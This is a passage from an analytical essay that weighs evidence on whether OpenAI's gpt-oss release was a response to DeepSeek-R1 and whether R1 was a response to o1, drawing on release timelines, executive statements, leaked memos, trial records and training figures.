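A synthetic control is a more careful version for cases with a single affected unit. Researchers weight several unaffected units so that their combination closely tracks the affected one before the event, then see whether the two diverge. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used this method in 2010 to estimate how a tobacco-control programme changed cigarette sales in California, building a synthetic California from a pool of 38 other states. The method works there because sales vary from year to year, so a combination that follows them closely has probably captured some of their causes. But OpenAI released no open-weight language models between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, so any developer that also released none matches it perfectly, and any release makes the match worse. The synthetic OpenAI would therefore consist of Anthropic and perhaps a few similar companies, and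 the perfect match would not help predict what OpenAI was likely to do next.

The usual significance test for a synthetic control treats each comparison unit in turn as if it were the affected one, and measures how often its divergence is as large as the affected unit's. With 38 comparison states, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1 in 39, or about 2.6 per cent. With four comparison developers it is 1 in 5, so even the clearest possible result would arise by chance 20 per cent of the time.

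Both methods also need a comparison group that the event did not affect. Every major developer could download R1 the day it was released, so comparing OpenAI with Anthropic can at most show that one reacted more strongly than the other. If R1 had made both companies more likely to publish by the same amount, the comparison would show no effect.

It is more useful to compare developers that differed in their exposure to R1 and to US policy. Developers outside the United States saw R1 but were less affected by US policy. The Chinese company Baidu had kept its leading Ernie models closed, but in February 2025 it announced that it would open Ernie 4.5, and it published the weights on 30 June. The revocation of Biden's order doesn't explain that change well, so US policy is less convincing as a general explanation for the move towards openness in 2025. But Baidu competed with DeepSeek for Chinese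 users and was probably more exposed to R1 than OpenAI was, so its reaction is only weak evidence about OpenAI's.

Studying many releases at once can average out coincidences like the one on 20 January, when R1 was released on the day of a presidential inauguration. Björkegren finds that yields on long-term US government bonds fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one. Attributing these movements to the releases requires assuming that release dates are random with respect to anything else that moves bond yields. One such coincidence among 47 dates has a limited effect on the average, but a study of R1 alone could not separate the effect of the release from that of the inauguration.

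### The reflection problem

Even data on many developers might not show whether they influence one another. The economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem in 1993. Someone who knows nothing about mirrors and sees a person and their reflection move together cannot tell which is causing the other to move. Similarly, if developers tend to be more open when their competitors are, they may be influencing one another, but they may also be reacting to the same market.

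A simple model shows why more data of the same kind does not help. Let *y*ᵢ be the share of its models that developer *i* publishes openly, and *x*ᵢ the share of its customers who want to run models themselves. Let *ȳ* and *x̄* be the averages for all developers in the same market, and suppose that

*y*ᵢ = α + β*ȳ* + γ*x̄* + δ*x*ᵢ.

Here β is the influence of other developers' openness, γ is the effect of demand across the market, and δ is the effect of a developer's own customers. Averaging the equation over the market shows that *ȳ* depends only on *x̄*. Substituting this back gives

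*y*ᵢ = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βδ)/(1 − β)]*x̄* + δ*x*ᵢ.

Data from many markets can reveal δ and the whole expression in square brackets, but not β and γ separately. Suppose δ is 1. The expression equals 1 if developers match half of any change in average openness (β = 0.5) and market demand has no direct effect (γ = 0). It also equals 1 if developers ignore one another (β = 0) and market demand has a direct effect of 1 (γ = 1). The data would look the same in both cases, but the consequences of a release would differ. An outside push towards openness that reaches every developer would have a total effect twice its direct effect if β is 0.5, because each developer also reacts to the others, but would not be amplified if β is 0.

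Shared changes, such as a new policy or a fall in training costs, raise every developer's openness together. If the researcher has not measured these changes and included them in the model, their effect looks like developers influencing one another. Knowing which developer moved first helps only a little, because developers react to a shared change at different speeds and can act in anticipation of one another.

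The best way to separate competitive response from policy, costs and demand is to find an event that made one developer more open for reasons unrelated to them. The leak of Meta's first LLaMA model comes close. Björkegren recounts that Meta announced the model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to approved researchers and officials, but that they leaked to the public on 3 March. Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. Because Meta did not choose the leak, a shared change in the industry is unlikely to explain it, so any later change in other developers' plans is better evidence of influence than a similar change after an ordinary release.

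Stability AI opened its language models that April, and The Information reported OpenAI's open-weight plan in May. Both could have been reactions to the leak. But the leak came a week after LLaMA's announcement and less than two weeks before GPT-4's launch, and either of those events could also have prompted them. Several such leaks, at different times and involving different developers, would give a much better estimate of how far openness spreads.

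## What statements, leaks and court documents can prove

Release dates and comparisons between developers fit several explanations for why gpt-oss was released. The people who decided to release it know more about their reasons than the dates show, and some of what they said and wrote is public. But they often stood to gain if people believed a particular explanation, so the weight of a statement depends on who made it, when, and for what audience.

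### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, strongest first, by what they can show about why a company published a model.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show at best | Who gains from the account | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal document written at the time | The reason for a decision and the orders that followed | The writer, who wants colleagues to agree or work harder | The writer may pick the most persuasive reason, and whoever releases the document may hold others back |
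| Sworn testimony | Who decided what, and when | The witness, and the side that the testimony helps | Witnesses forget or defend themselves, and lawyers choose the questions |
| Named statement made at the time | What the company had committed to in public by that date | The company, which wants customers, investors or officials on its side | Companies leave out rivals and unflattering motives |
| Named statement made later | A motive the company had left out before | The speaker, whose interests may have changed since | Hindsight can supply a reason that nobody had at the time |
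| Report from an anonymous source | That a plan or document existed | The source, who may want to promote the plan or stop it | Readers cannot judge what the source knew |
| Outsider's reading | An explanation worth checking | The commentator, who may want attention or have a product to sell | It often rests on the timing alone |

Internal documents rank first because colleagues have to act on them and often know enough to notice a false reason. Testimony ranks above public statements because lying under oath is a crime and the other side can question the witness. These safeguards work better for facts than for motives, since an old email can show that a witness gave the wrong date for a meeting, but hardly anything can prove that they gave the wrong reason for a decision.

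The order is only a default. A precise public admission can be stronger evidence than a vague memo, especially if it goes against the speaker's interests, and an anonymous report becomes much stronger once the company confirms it.

Outsiders' interpretations are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, even when they are plausible. eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”* said DeepSeek's success had probably led Altman to reconsider open source, citing the DeepSeek app's rise to the top of the charts. That rise gave OpenAI a reason to respond, but it is not evidence that OpenAI did. Some outsiders also have an interest in how a release is seen. Hugging Face benefits when people regard open-weight models as nationally important, and its head, Clement Delangue, called the release of gpt-oss "critically important" and linked it to the White House's AI plan, according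 to Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025).

### OpenAI's statements from January to March 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Altman called it "an impressive model" on X and added, "we will pull up some releases". The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes the post. Companies rarely say this directly that a rival will change their release dates. But Altman did not name the releases. gpt-oss is very unlikely to have been one of them, because four days later OpenAI was still only discussing whether to publish weights. He also had a reason to promise faster releases whether or not he could deliver them, since customers who expect something better soon are less likely to switch to a competitor.

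In the Reddit session of 31 January, Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" but said that open weights were not its top priority. The second statement is more believable because it was less welcome to the many Reddit users who wanted open weights. The admission was likely to please them and carried little risk for OpenAI.

The timing of Altman's answer, 11 days after R1's release, is not good evidence that R1 changed his mind. He was answering a user's question, which may have been asked that week because R1 was famous, and he could have given the same answer if he had held that view for years. When another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed his plans for future models, Altman replied that R1 was very good and that OpenAI would produce better models but keep less of a lead than before, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of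 history’* (2025). He did not say whether his plans had changed.

Altman did credit R1 when a user asked about a different subject, whether OpenAI would reveal the text in which its models reason before answering. OpenAI kept most of this text hidden, while DeepSeek displayed it. Altman promised a more detailed version soon and wrote "credit to r1 for updating us", eWeek reports. OpenAI had made the change in its o3-mini model by 7 February, according to *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025).

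OpenAI's chief executive had credited a rival for the change, but a week later the company attributed it to users. Its explanation to TechRadar, reported in *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*, began "Users have told us" and did not mention R1. Both accounts may be true, because users who had seen R1's reasoning probably asked OpenAI for the same. But an official explanation can omit a rival that the company has credited elsewhere, which is a further reason to read little into the absence of any named rival in OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss.

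The episode is also slight evidence that R1 did not cause Altman's views on open source. In that session, he credited R1 for the display of reasoning but not for open weights. However, these were quick replies to strangers, and he may not have considered each one carefully.

By the time OpenAI announced its open-weight model on 31 March, its executives were giving several reasons for it. Altman cited a long-standing interest. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, cited demand. In a statement that Willison reproduces, he said OpenAI had learned from conversations with startups and developers that they needed to fine-tune models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. Chris Lehane gave a geopolitical reason in a post the same day, saying that American AI needed a balance between open and closed models to prevail over China's.

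Lightcap, who dealt with customers, and Lehane, who dealt with governments, each gave the reason that suited his job. Lapowsky's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes Lehane as a longtime Democratic operative who had worked for Airbnb and the crypto industry and now advanced OpenAI's interests. Days before the post, Lehane told a conference in Washington that the United States risked losing to China if it restricted the use of copyrighted material for training AI, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI’s Chris Lehane* (2025). Goldman's *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (2025) reports that Altman told a Senate committee in May that badly designed regulation could slow America down.

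OpenAI had also used competition with China as an argument for keeping models closed. In January 2025, it said it needed to work with the US government to protect its most capable models from "adversaries and competitors". *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day* (Goldman, 2025) presents this alongside Lehane's post, which still praised closed models for protecting America's advantage. If competition with China can justify both withholding a model and publishing it, it does little to explain why OpenAI moved from the first to the second. The post does hint at a recent change of mind, because Lehane wrote that the need for a balance was "becoming increasingly clear". That wording fits a reaction to events of early 2025 somewhat better than a plan left over from 2022, though Lehane did not mention R1, which was one of those events.

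### Two accounts in August 2025

At a briefing before the launch of gpt-oss on 5 August, OpenAI told reporters that the models were a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called them complementary to its other products. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) reports this explanation and adds the reporter's own view that the release was "clearly a strategic response" to open-source competition.

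OpenAI also declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese models at the launch, saying that others could run the tests. But its own safety tests had compared gpt-oss with several Chinese models.

Later that month, Altman gave reporters a different account over dinner. Goldman (2025), in *China’s DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*, quotes him as saying that without OpenAI's release the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open-source models". He said this "was a factor in our decision, for sure", and that it "loomed large", although it was not the only one.

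How much Altman's remark proves depends on the claim being tested. It is good evidence that Chinese open-weight models in general influenced OpenAI. Altman was the person best placed to know, and his remark departed from the explanation the company had prepared for the launch. It was also somewhat unflattering, because he was admitting that rivals might dominate the market if OpenAI did not act.

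The remark is also some evidence that the models' openness mattered, apart from their price or ability. Altman was worried about what other people would build on, and a model with downloadable weights is much easier to build on than one its developer can change or withdraw. If DeepSeek and the other Chinese companies had sold access to equally good models but kept the weights private, he would have had much less reason to worry about this.

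But Altman might have said the same thing if Chinese models had hardly mattered to the decision. Two weeks before the launch, the White House had called for more American open-weight models, so OpenAI could gain favour in Washington by presenting gpt-oss as a defence against China. At the launch, Altman praised "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". At the dinner, however, he departed from government policy by doubting that US export controls on chips would work, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*. A wish to please the government is therefore less likely to fully explain his remark about open models.

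Hindsight could also have distorted Altman's account. Between OpenAI's announcement in March and the dinner in August, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released strong open-weight models. Altman could have started to worry about Chinese dominance during those months and then remembered the worry as a reason for the original decision. Lehane's post shows that OpenAI was already linking open weights to competition with China on 31 March, so the argument was not an afterthought. But Lehane had the same interest in pleasing Washington, so his post does not remove the doubt about motive.

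The remark is much weaker evidence about R1. Altman names no model or company in the quoted words. Goldman's paraphrase mentions DeepSeek, and NDTV's mentions DeepSeek and Kimi K2. Altman may well have brought up both at the dinner. But Kimi K2 came out months after OpenAI had committed to an open-weight model, so NDTV's paraphrase can't be fully correct as an explanation of the original decision.

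Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that Altman would say something like this if Chinese open-weight models influenced the decision, and a 20 per cent chance if they did not. The likelihood ratio is 3, so someone who started at 40 per cent would move to 67 per cent. The narrower claim is that OpenAI would have published no weights in 2025 without R1. Even if that is false, Altman could have made the remark sincerely, because other Chinese models might have worried him or R1 might have changed only the date. If the chance of the remark is 60 per cent when the narrower claim is true and 45 per cent when it is false, the ratio is 1.3, and 40 per cent rises only to 47. On these guesses, the remark is substantial evidence for the broad claim that Chinese models influenced the decision and weak evidence for the narrower one, but it is not decisive for either.

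### The "code red" memo

OpenAI's reaction to another rival, Google, is an example of stronger evidence. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff, writing that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT". He said that a new reasoning model, due the following week, had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) takes these details from The Information's report.

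The memo also postponed other work, including advertising plans that OpenAI was counting on for revenue. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, mentions daily calls and temporary transfers between teams. A chief executive might exaggerate a threat to motivate staff, but he is less likely to postpone a source of income over a threat he does not take seriously.

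The memo is well reported for a leak. The Information and The Wall Street Journal both described it, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited unnamed people familiar with it. Most other articles repeated these reports, so they don't make them more reliable. OpenAI's leaders then discussed the code red publicly. Lightcap answered questions about it on stage on 9 December, according to Fortune (2025), and Altman spoke about it in a podcast published on 18 December.

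OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 the week after the memo, but even this evidence does not establish everything about the release. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, denied that GPT-5.2 was a response to Gemini 3 but said that the extra resources from the code red had helped to speed it up. If a company launches a model earlier because of a rival, the timing is still a response, so Simo's denial can apply only to the decision to make the model.

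The lead time supports Simo on that point. Altman described a model that was already beating Gemini 3 in tests 13 days after Gemini 3 came out, so OpenAI must have begun it before Gemini 3's release. The memo's effect on the release date is less certain, because the memo already gave the following week as the date, and the staff it transferred had at most about ten days to bring the launch forward. An earlier push could have done more, since PPC Land reports that OpenAI had previously declared a less urgent "code orange" to improve ChatGPT. If that order came before Gemini 3, Google's release intensified work that was already under way.

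An equivalent document for gpt-oss would be a memo from February or March 2025 in which Altman named R1 and assigned people to an open-weight model. No such memo is public, but something related may exist. In the December podcast, Altman recalled that DeepSeek had posed a similar threat earlier that year and said "there was a code red back then, too". He said this on the record but after the fact, and he gave no details of what staff had to do.

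If that alarm was already in force on 31 January, OpenAI was reacting urgently to R1 while its chief executive was saying that open weights were not the top priority. Its first response would then have been something else, such as bringing releases forward, as he had promised on X. A strong reaction to R1 therefore doesn't prove that R1 caused gpt-oss. The text of the order could answer much of the question, because it would show whether the tasks included an open-weight model.

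### The record of *Musk v. Altman*

The largest public collection of OpenAI's internal documents comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI. Musk sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors there was no record of a promise to open-source everything (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

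Both sides chose documents to support these arguments. In 2016, for example, Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI, and Musk replied "Yup". Robertson (2026) describes how Savitt used such emails when questioning Musk. Local News Matters reports that Savitt also had Musk confirm that xAI had not open-sourced its most current models. These facts helped OpenAI argue that Musk had accepted secrecy, but they have no bearing on why OpenAI published weights in 2025. A reader who treated the exhibits as a fair sample of OpenAI's emails would also overestimate how often its leaders discussed openness.

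Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of a list by the news site The Verge, describes about 80 exhibits released by 1 May. Most date from 2015 to 2020, and many concern Musk's donations or the lease on an office building. Apart from a summary of agreed facts, only three are from 2025 or later: a text in which Musk invited Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg to join a bid for OpenAI, the bid itself, and a post by Musk about Tesla. None concerns gpt-oss. The list is incomplete, since it stops more than two weeks before the verdict and lacks the October 2022 email about Stability AI.

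No known testimony explains the 2025 decision either. Local News Matters (2026) reports that Altman testified about OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary, Microsoft's investment and Musk's departure. Any testimony from him about gpt-oss would have come from a defendant with a strong interest in appearing committed to openness. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former colleagues, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

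On 18 May, the jury found that Musk had sued after the three-year limit had passed, and it did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The time limit helps to explain why the record is so old. Because Musk sued in 2024, the lawyers had to argue about events before about 2021 and what he knew of them. A model from 2025 was of little use to OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy, who argued, according to KTVU, that any trust between Musk and the company had ended in September 2020, when he stopped donating.

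OpenAI could have presented gpt-oss as proof that it still shared its technology. Musk could have used a memo showing that OpenAI released the model only because of DeepSeek to argue that openness had become a commercial tactic. The absence of such a memo from the trial is some evidence that none exists, but only to the extent that Musk's lawyers were likely to obtain it and show it to the jury.

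The trial was about much earlier events, so it was unlikely to bring to light a document naming R1 as the reason for gpt-oss. Suppose the chance of such a document emerging was 5 per cent if R1 was the reason and 1 per cent if it was not. Its absence then lowers the probability that R1 was the reason from 40 per cent to 39. If a court had instead ordered OpenAI to hand over everything about the 2025 decision, the chance of finding such a document might have been 80 per cent if R1 was the reason and still 1 per cent if it was not. Its absence would then lower the probability from 40 per cent to 12.

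## Was DeepSeek-R1 a response to OpenAI's o1?

DeepSeek publishes far more than OpenAI about how it trains its models, but very little about why it builds or releases them. No lawsuit has made its emails public, and its founder rarely gives interviews. Observers therefore have to rely mainly on dates, training figures and technical papers to judge whether R1 was a response to o1. This evidence suggests that o1 probably influenced when DeepSeek built a reasoning model, but that DeepSeek would have published the model's weights anyway.

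Researchers often treat it as established that R1 was a response to o1. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025), for example, describes R1 as "a representative model for replicating o1" and presents it as part of a wider effort that began when o1 came out. That description fits the order of events but doesn't show what DeepSeek would have done without o1.

### The dates

| Date | Event | Days after o1-preview |
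|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 0 |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek offers R1-Lite-Preview through its chat service | 69 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI dates a newer version of o1, which DeepSeek calls o1-1217 | 96 |
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3, a general-purpose model | about 105 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1, which it built on V3's base model | 130 |

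The apparent speed of the response depends on which models one compares. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, mainly compares R1 with o1-1217, which came out only 34 days earlier. But DeepSeek had offered R1-Lite-Preview four weeks before o1-1217, so o1-1217 cannot have prompted the project. R1-Lite-Preview is also a better guide than R1 to how quickly DeepSeek could have reacted. It had fewer parameters than R1, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, but it was already a reasoning model that the public could use, and it came out 69 days after o1-preview.

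Taboga and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) both give 20 January 2025 as R1's release date. An expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* implies 17 January, because it includes a ranking of models from 24 January and describes that date as one week after the release, but this is probably loose wording.

### Was there enough time?

DeepSeek discloses both the GPU-hours and the number of GPUs for its main training runs, so converting GPU-hours to days requires few assumptions. The figures for V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and those for R1 from the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*. All the GPUs were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

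| Stage | GPU-hours | GPUs | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | 2,048 | 54.2 |
| V3: training on longer texts, and post-training | 124,000 | 2,048 | 2.5 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | 512 | 8.2 |
| Creating data for R1 | 5,000 | 512 (assumed) | 0.4 |
| R1 | 41,000 | 512 | 3.3 |

V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours come to about 57 days, and the work specific to R1 adds about 12. *DeepSeek Researcher Predicts Significant Progress in 2025* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports a post in which Daya Guo, a DeepSeek researcher, said that training R1 took two to three weeks, somewhat longer than 12 days. Guo also recalled watching R1-Zero improve over the Chinese New Year holiday, but that holiday began after R1's release, so he must have been describing a later run.

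R1 therefore passes the hoop test easily. DeepSeek could have started its reinforcement learning months after o1-preview and still finished by January. It could even have trained V3 from scratch in that time, because all the training stages together take less than 70 days. Adding 50% for interruptions, as Apertus's developers did, gives just over 100 days, well short of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1. These figures leave out earlier research and trial runs, which DeepSeek doesn't report in full.

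V3 may still have been in training before OpenAI released o1-preview. DeepSeek must have begun pretraining by about the end of October to publish V3 in late December, but could have begun much earlier. V3's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, but as with gpt-oss, the cutoff shows little about when training started. The start date matters less for V3 than for R1, since DeepSeek had reason to build a better general-purpose model whether or not o1 existed.

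The V3 report also shows that work on R1 was well advanced when V3 was published in December. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to teach V3 to check and reconsider its answers, then used V3 to help prepare the training data for the final R1.

### What DeepSeek was doing before o1

The main training method behind R1 is older than o1. DeepSeek introduced it, under the name group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer questions and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse the answer is than the rest of its group:

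*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. PPO, an older method, needs a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves computing.

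In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition problems from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. To make R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a much larger model, with no worked examples to imitate and with rewards mainly for correct final answers. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, while its reasoning grew much longer. *DeepSeek-R1* credits OpenAI's o1 models with being the first to improve results by lengthening the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

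DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a similar research direction in July 2024, two months before o1-preview. He told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that DeepSeek was betting on mathematics and code, among other areas. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go, as closed systems with checkable answers, where a model might become highly intelligent by teaching itself. This is close to a description of R1-Zero. The interview is evidence that DeepSeek had a stated intention and some staffed research behind it, but not that it had a trained model or a release date.

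One sentence in the expanded R1 paper might show that DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason before OpenAI launched o1. DeepSeek writes that it "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1. If "prior to the launch" describes the experiments, DeepSeek ran them in August or early September. But the phrase could instead describe only Alibaba's release of Qwen2-Math-7B. DeepSeek's stated purpose was to use a model that had not been exposed to o1-style reasoning, which requires only that the model be older than o1. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of an early start.

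The test cases for R1's programming problems also point to the autumn. DeepSeek prepared them with its V2.5 model, which it released in September 2024. Unless it used an earlier internal version, it prepared them at most a few days before the release of o1-preview, and more probably afterwards.

DeepSeek's failed experiments are better evidence that o1 made a difference. Reinforcement learning gave no useful improvement on AIME with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but it worked with models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion. The 230-billion model was DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024. By then DeepSeek had the method and a large enough model, yet it didn't offer a reasoning model until six months later, ten weeks after o1-preview.

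Suppose that, without o1, DeepSeek's first reasoning model was equally likely to appear on any day in the year after V2. It would then have had a 19 per cent chance of appearing in the 69 days after o1-preview. If o1 prompted the model, a 50 per cent chance of its appearing that quickly seems reasonable. The likelihood ratio is then 2.6, which would raise the probability that o1 prompted the model from, say, 40 per cent to 64 per cent. Both chances are guesses, and if DeepSeek's research was already close to success in September, the ratio would be nearer to 1.

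If o1 did redirect DeepSeek's research, it did so mainly by showing that long reasoning was worth the effort. OpenAI did not publish its method, so DeepSeek had to find out for itself that a simple method worked. DeepSeek describes two more complicated approaches that failed early in R1's development. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct. It also tried a search method inspired by the Go program AlphaGo, but there are far more possible sentences than possible moves in Go.

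The comparisons with o1 in *DeepSeek-R1* are weaker evidence that R1 was a response to o1 than they look. DeepSeek reports scores on AIME 2024 of 79.8 per cent for R1 and 79.2 per cent for o1-1217, and writes that no earlier published method had matched the o1 models in general reasoning. DeepSeek therefore used o1 as its standard for R1 when it wrote the paper. But any company that finished a reasoning model in January 2025 would have compared it with the best one available, even if it had started work years before.

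The published account of the project's origin also changed. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Nature* that September, does not mention o1 in its introduction. The stated motive is a hypothesis that imitating human reasoning may prevent a model from finding better ways to reason. This may well have been a motive from the start. But its prominence in the later version is weak evidence against o1's influence, because a scientific journal expects a scientific rationale and o1 was no longer new.

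### Publishing the weights

o1 is not needed to explain why DeepSeek published R1's weights. DeepSeek had been publishing weights since its first model, DeepSeek Coder, on 2 November 2023. It followed this with a general language model the same month, and in 2024 with its MoE and mathematics models, V2, Coder-V2, V2.5 and V3. Including R1, that makes nine open-weight launches in 445 days, or one every 56 days on average, and no gap between them was as long as 130 days. DeepSeek would almost certainly have published some open-weight model within 130 days of o1-preview even if OpenAI had released nothing.

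R1-Lite-Preview was an exception, since DeepSeek offered it only through its own service. But when DeepSeek launched the preview, two months before R1, it promised that open-source models would follow, though it gave no date.

Liang had also committed to openness before o1. In the July 2024 interview, he said that DeepSeek would not become a closed company, and that a closed model gives only temporary protection against competitors. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business, and said it helped to attract talented people. Liang was recruiting, so he had a reason to say this, but DeepSeek's record supports him. He also said that secrecy would not stop others from overtaking OpenAI. Competition with OpenAI may therefore have influenced DeepSeek's openness in general, even though o1 did not.

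Other companies that built reasoning models after o1 also kept to their usual practice on releasing weights. Alibaba, which regularly published weights, did so for QwQ-32B-Preview in November 2024. Google kept Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking closed in December, like its other Gemini models. If o1 had pushed competitors towards openness, at least some of them would probably have changed their practice.

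o1 could still have influenced the form of R1's release. DeepSeek displayed R1's reasoning, chose the MIT licence and published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's output, all of which made R1 more attractive to anyone frustrated by o1's secrecy. But in *DeepSeek-R1* the company gives only a general reason for publishing the models, which is to support researchers.

### The same day as Kimi k1.5

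Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on 20 January 2025, the same day as R1. The two companies had worked on similar methods. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) lists Moonshot's report as *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*. Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot did not publish its model's weights.

The shared release date of R1 and k1.5 could be a coincidence rather than a sign of a race. If k1.5 had been equally likely to appear on any day from 30 days before R1 to 30 days after it, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 61, or 1.6 per cent. But Chinese New Year fell on 29 January, and both companies had reason to launch before their staff and customers went on holiday. If each independently picked one of the ten working days from 13 to 24 January at random, the chance rises to 10 per cent. Observers would also have noticed a match with some other company, and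 with four possible companies the chance of at least one match is 34 per cent.

If a company racing DeepSeek would have launched on the same day half the time, the likelihood ratio in favour of a race is 5 for someone who suspected Moonshot in advance, but only about 1.5 for someone who would have been equally struck by any of the four. No public evidence shows that either company knew the other's launch date. Even if one did, it could have moved its announcement by only a few days, because both had a finished model and a long technical report ready.

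A common target is a better explanation than a race for why OpenAI and DeepSeek both had reasoning models that winter. OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot all presented such models within 130 days. If five companies had each picked a random date in a two-year period, the chance of all five dates falling within 130 days of one another would be about 0.4 per cent, or about 6 per cent in a one-year period. The cluster is less surprising than these figures suggest, because they leave out companies that took longer, such as Anthropic and xAI, but chance alone is still an unlikely explanation.

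The cluster could have formed because every company learned from o1 what to aim for, or because their base models became good enough for reinforcement learning at about the same time. The second explanation is plausible because, in DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models, reinforcement learning worked only above a certain size. However, DeepSeek's large model had been ready since May, so o1 explains the timing better, at least for DeepSeek.

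### Did R1 learn from o1's outputs?

Soon after R1's release, reports appeared that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of training it on the outputs of OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek told referees during peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text.

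The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI models, and that DeepSeek's base model may have learned from them indirectly. But the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, so these answers must have come almost entirely from models older than o1, such as GPT-4. Any substantial use of o1's outputs would have had to happen later, in post-training.

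Post-training is harder to check because DeepSeek has not published the data. The January version of the paper lists several ways DeepSeek collected the first reasoning examples for R1, including "directly prompting models", but does not name the models. The expanded version describes a process that starts with R1-Zero's answers, which people and V3 then rewrote. Copying o1's reasoning would have been difficult, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of it.

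DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1 and so cannot have learned from o1's outputs. The resulting model scored 22.3 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for the version Alibaba had trained to follow instructions and 9.3 for GPT-4o. This shows that a model can learn to reason better without o1's outputs, although 22.3 per cent is far below R1's score. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure about R1's training data, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

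Even proof of copying would show that R1 depended on OpenAI's models, not why DeepSeek built it. If R1 needed o1's outputs to reach its level of ability, it would count as a competitive response, as would any model that depends on distillation from a rival. But DeepSeek might have planned a reasoning model long before o1 and used o1's outputs only because they were a cheap source of data. It could also have rushed to match o1 without using its outputs. Copying from GPT-4 would show dependence on OpenAI, but not on o1. Copying also wouldn't explain why DeepSeek published the weights, since it could have sold access to the model instead.

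## Was gpt-oss a response to DeepSeek-R1?

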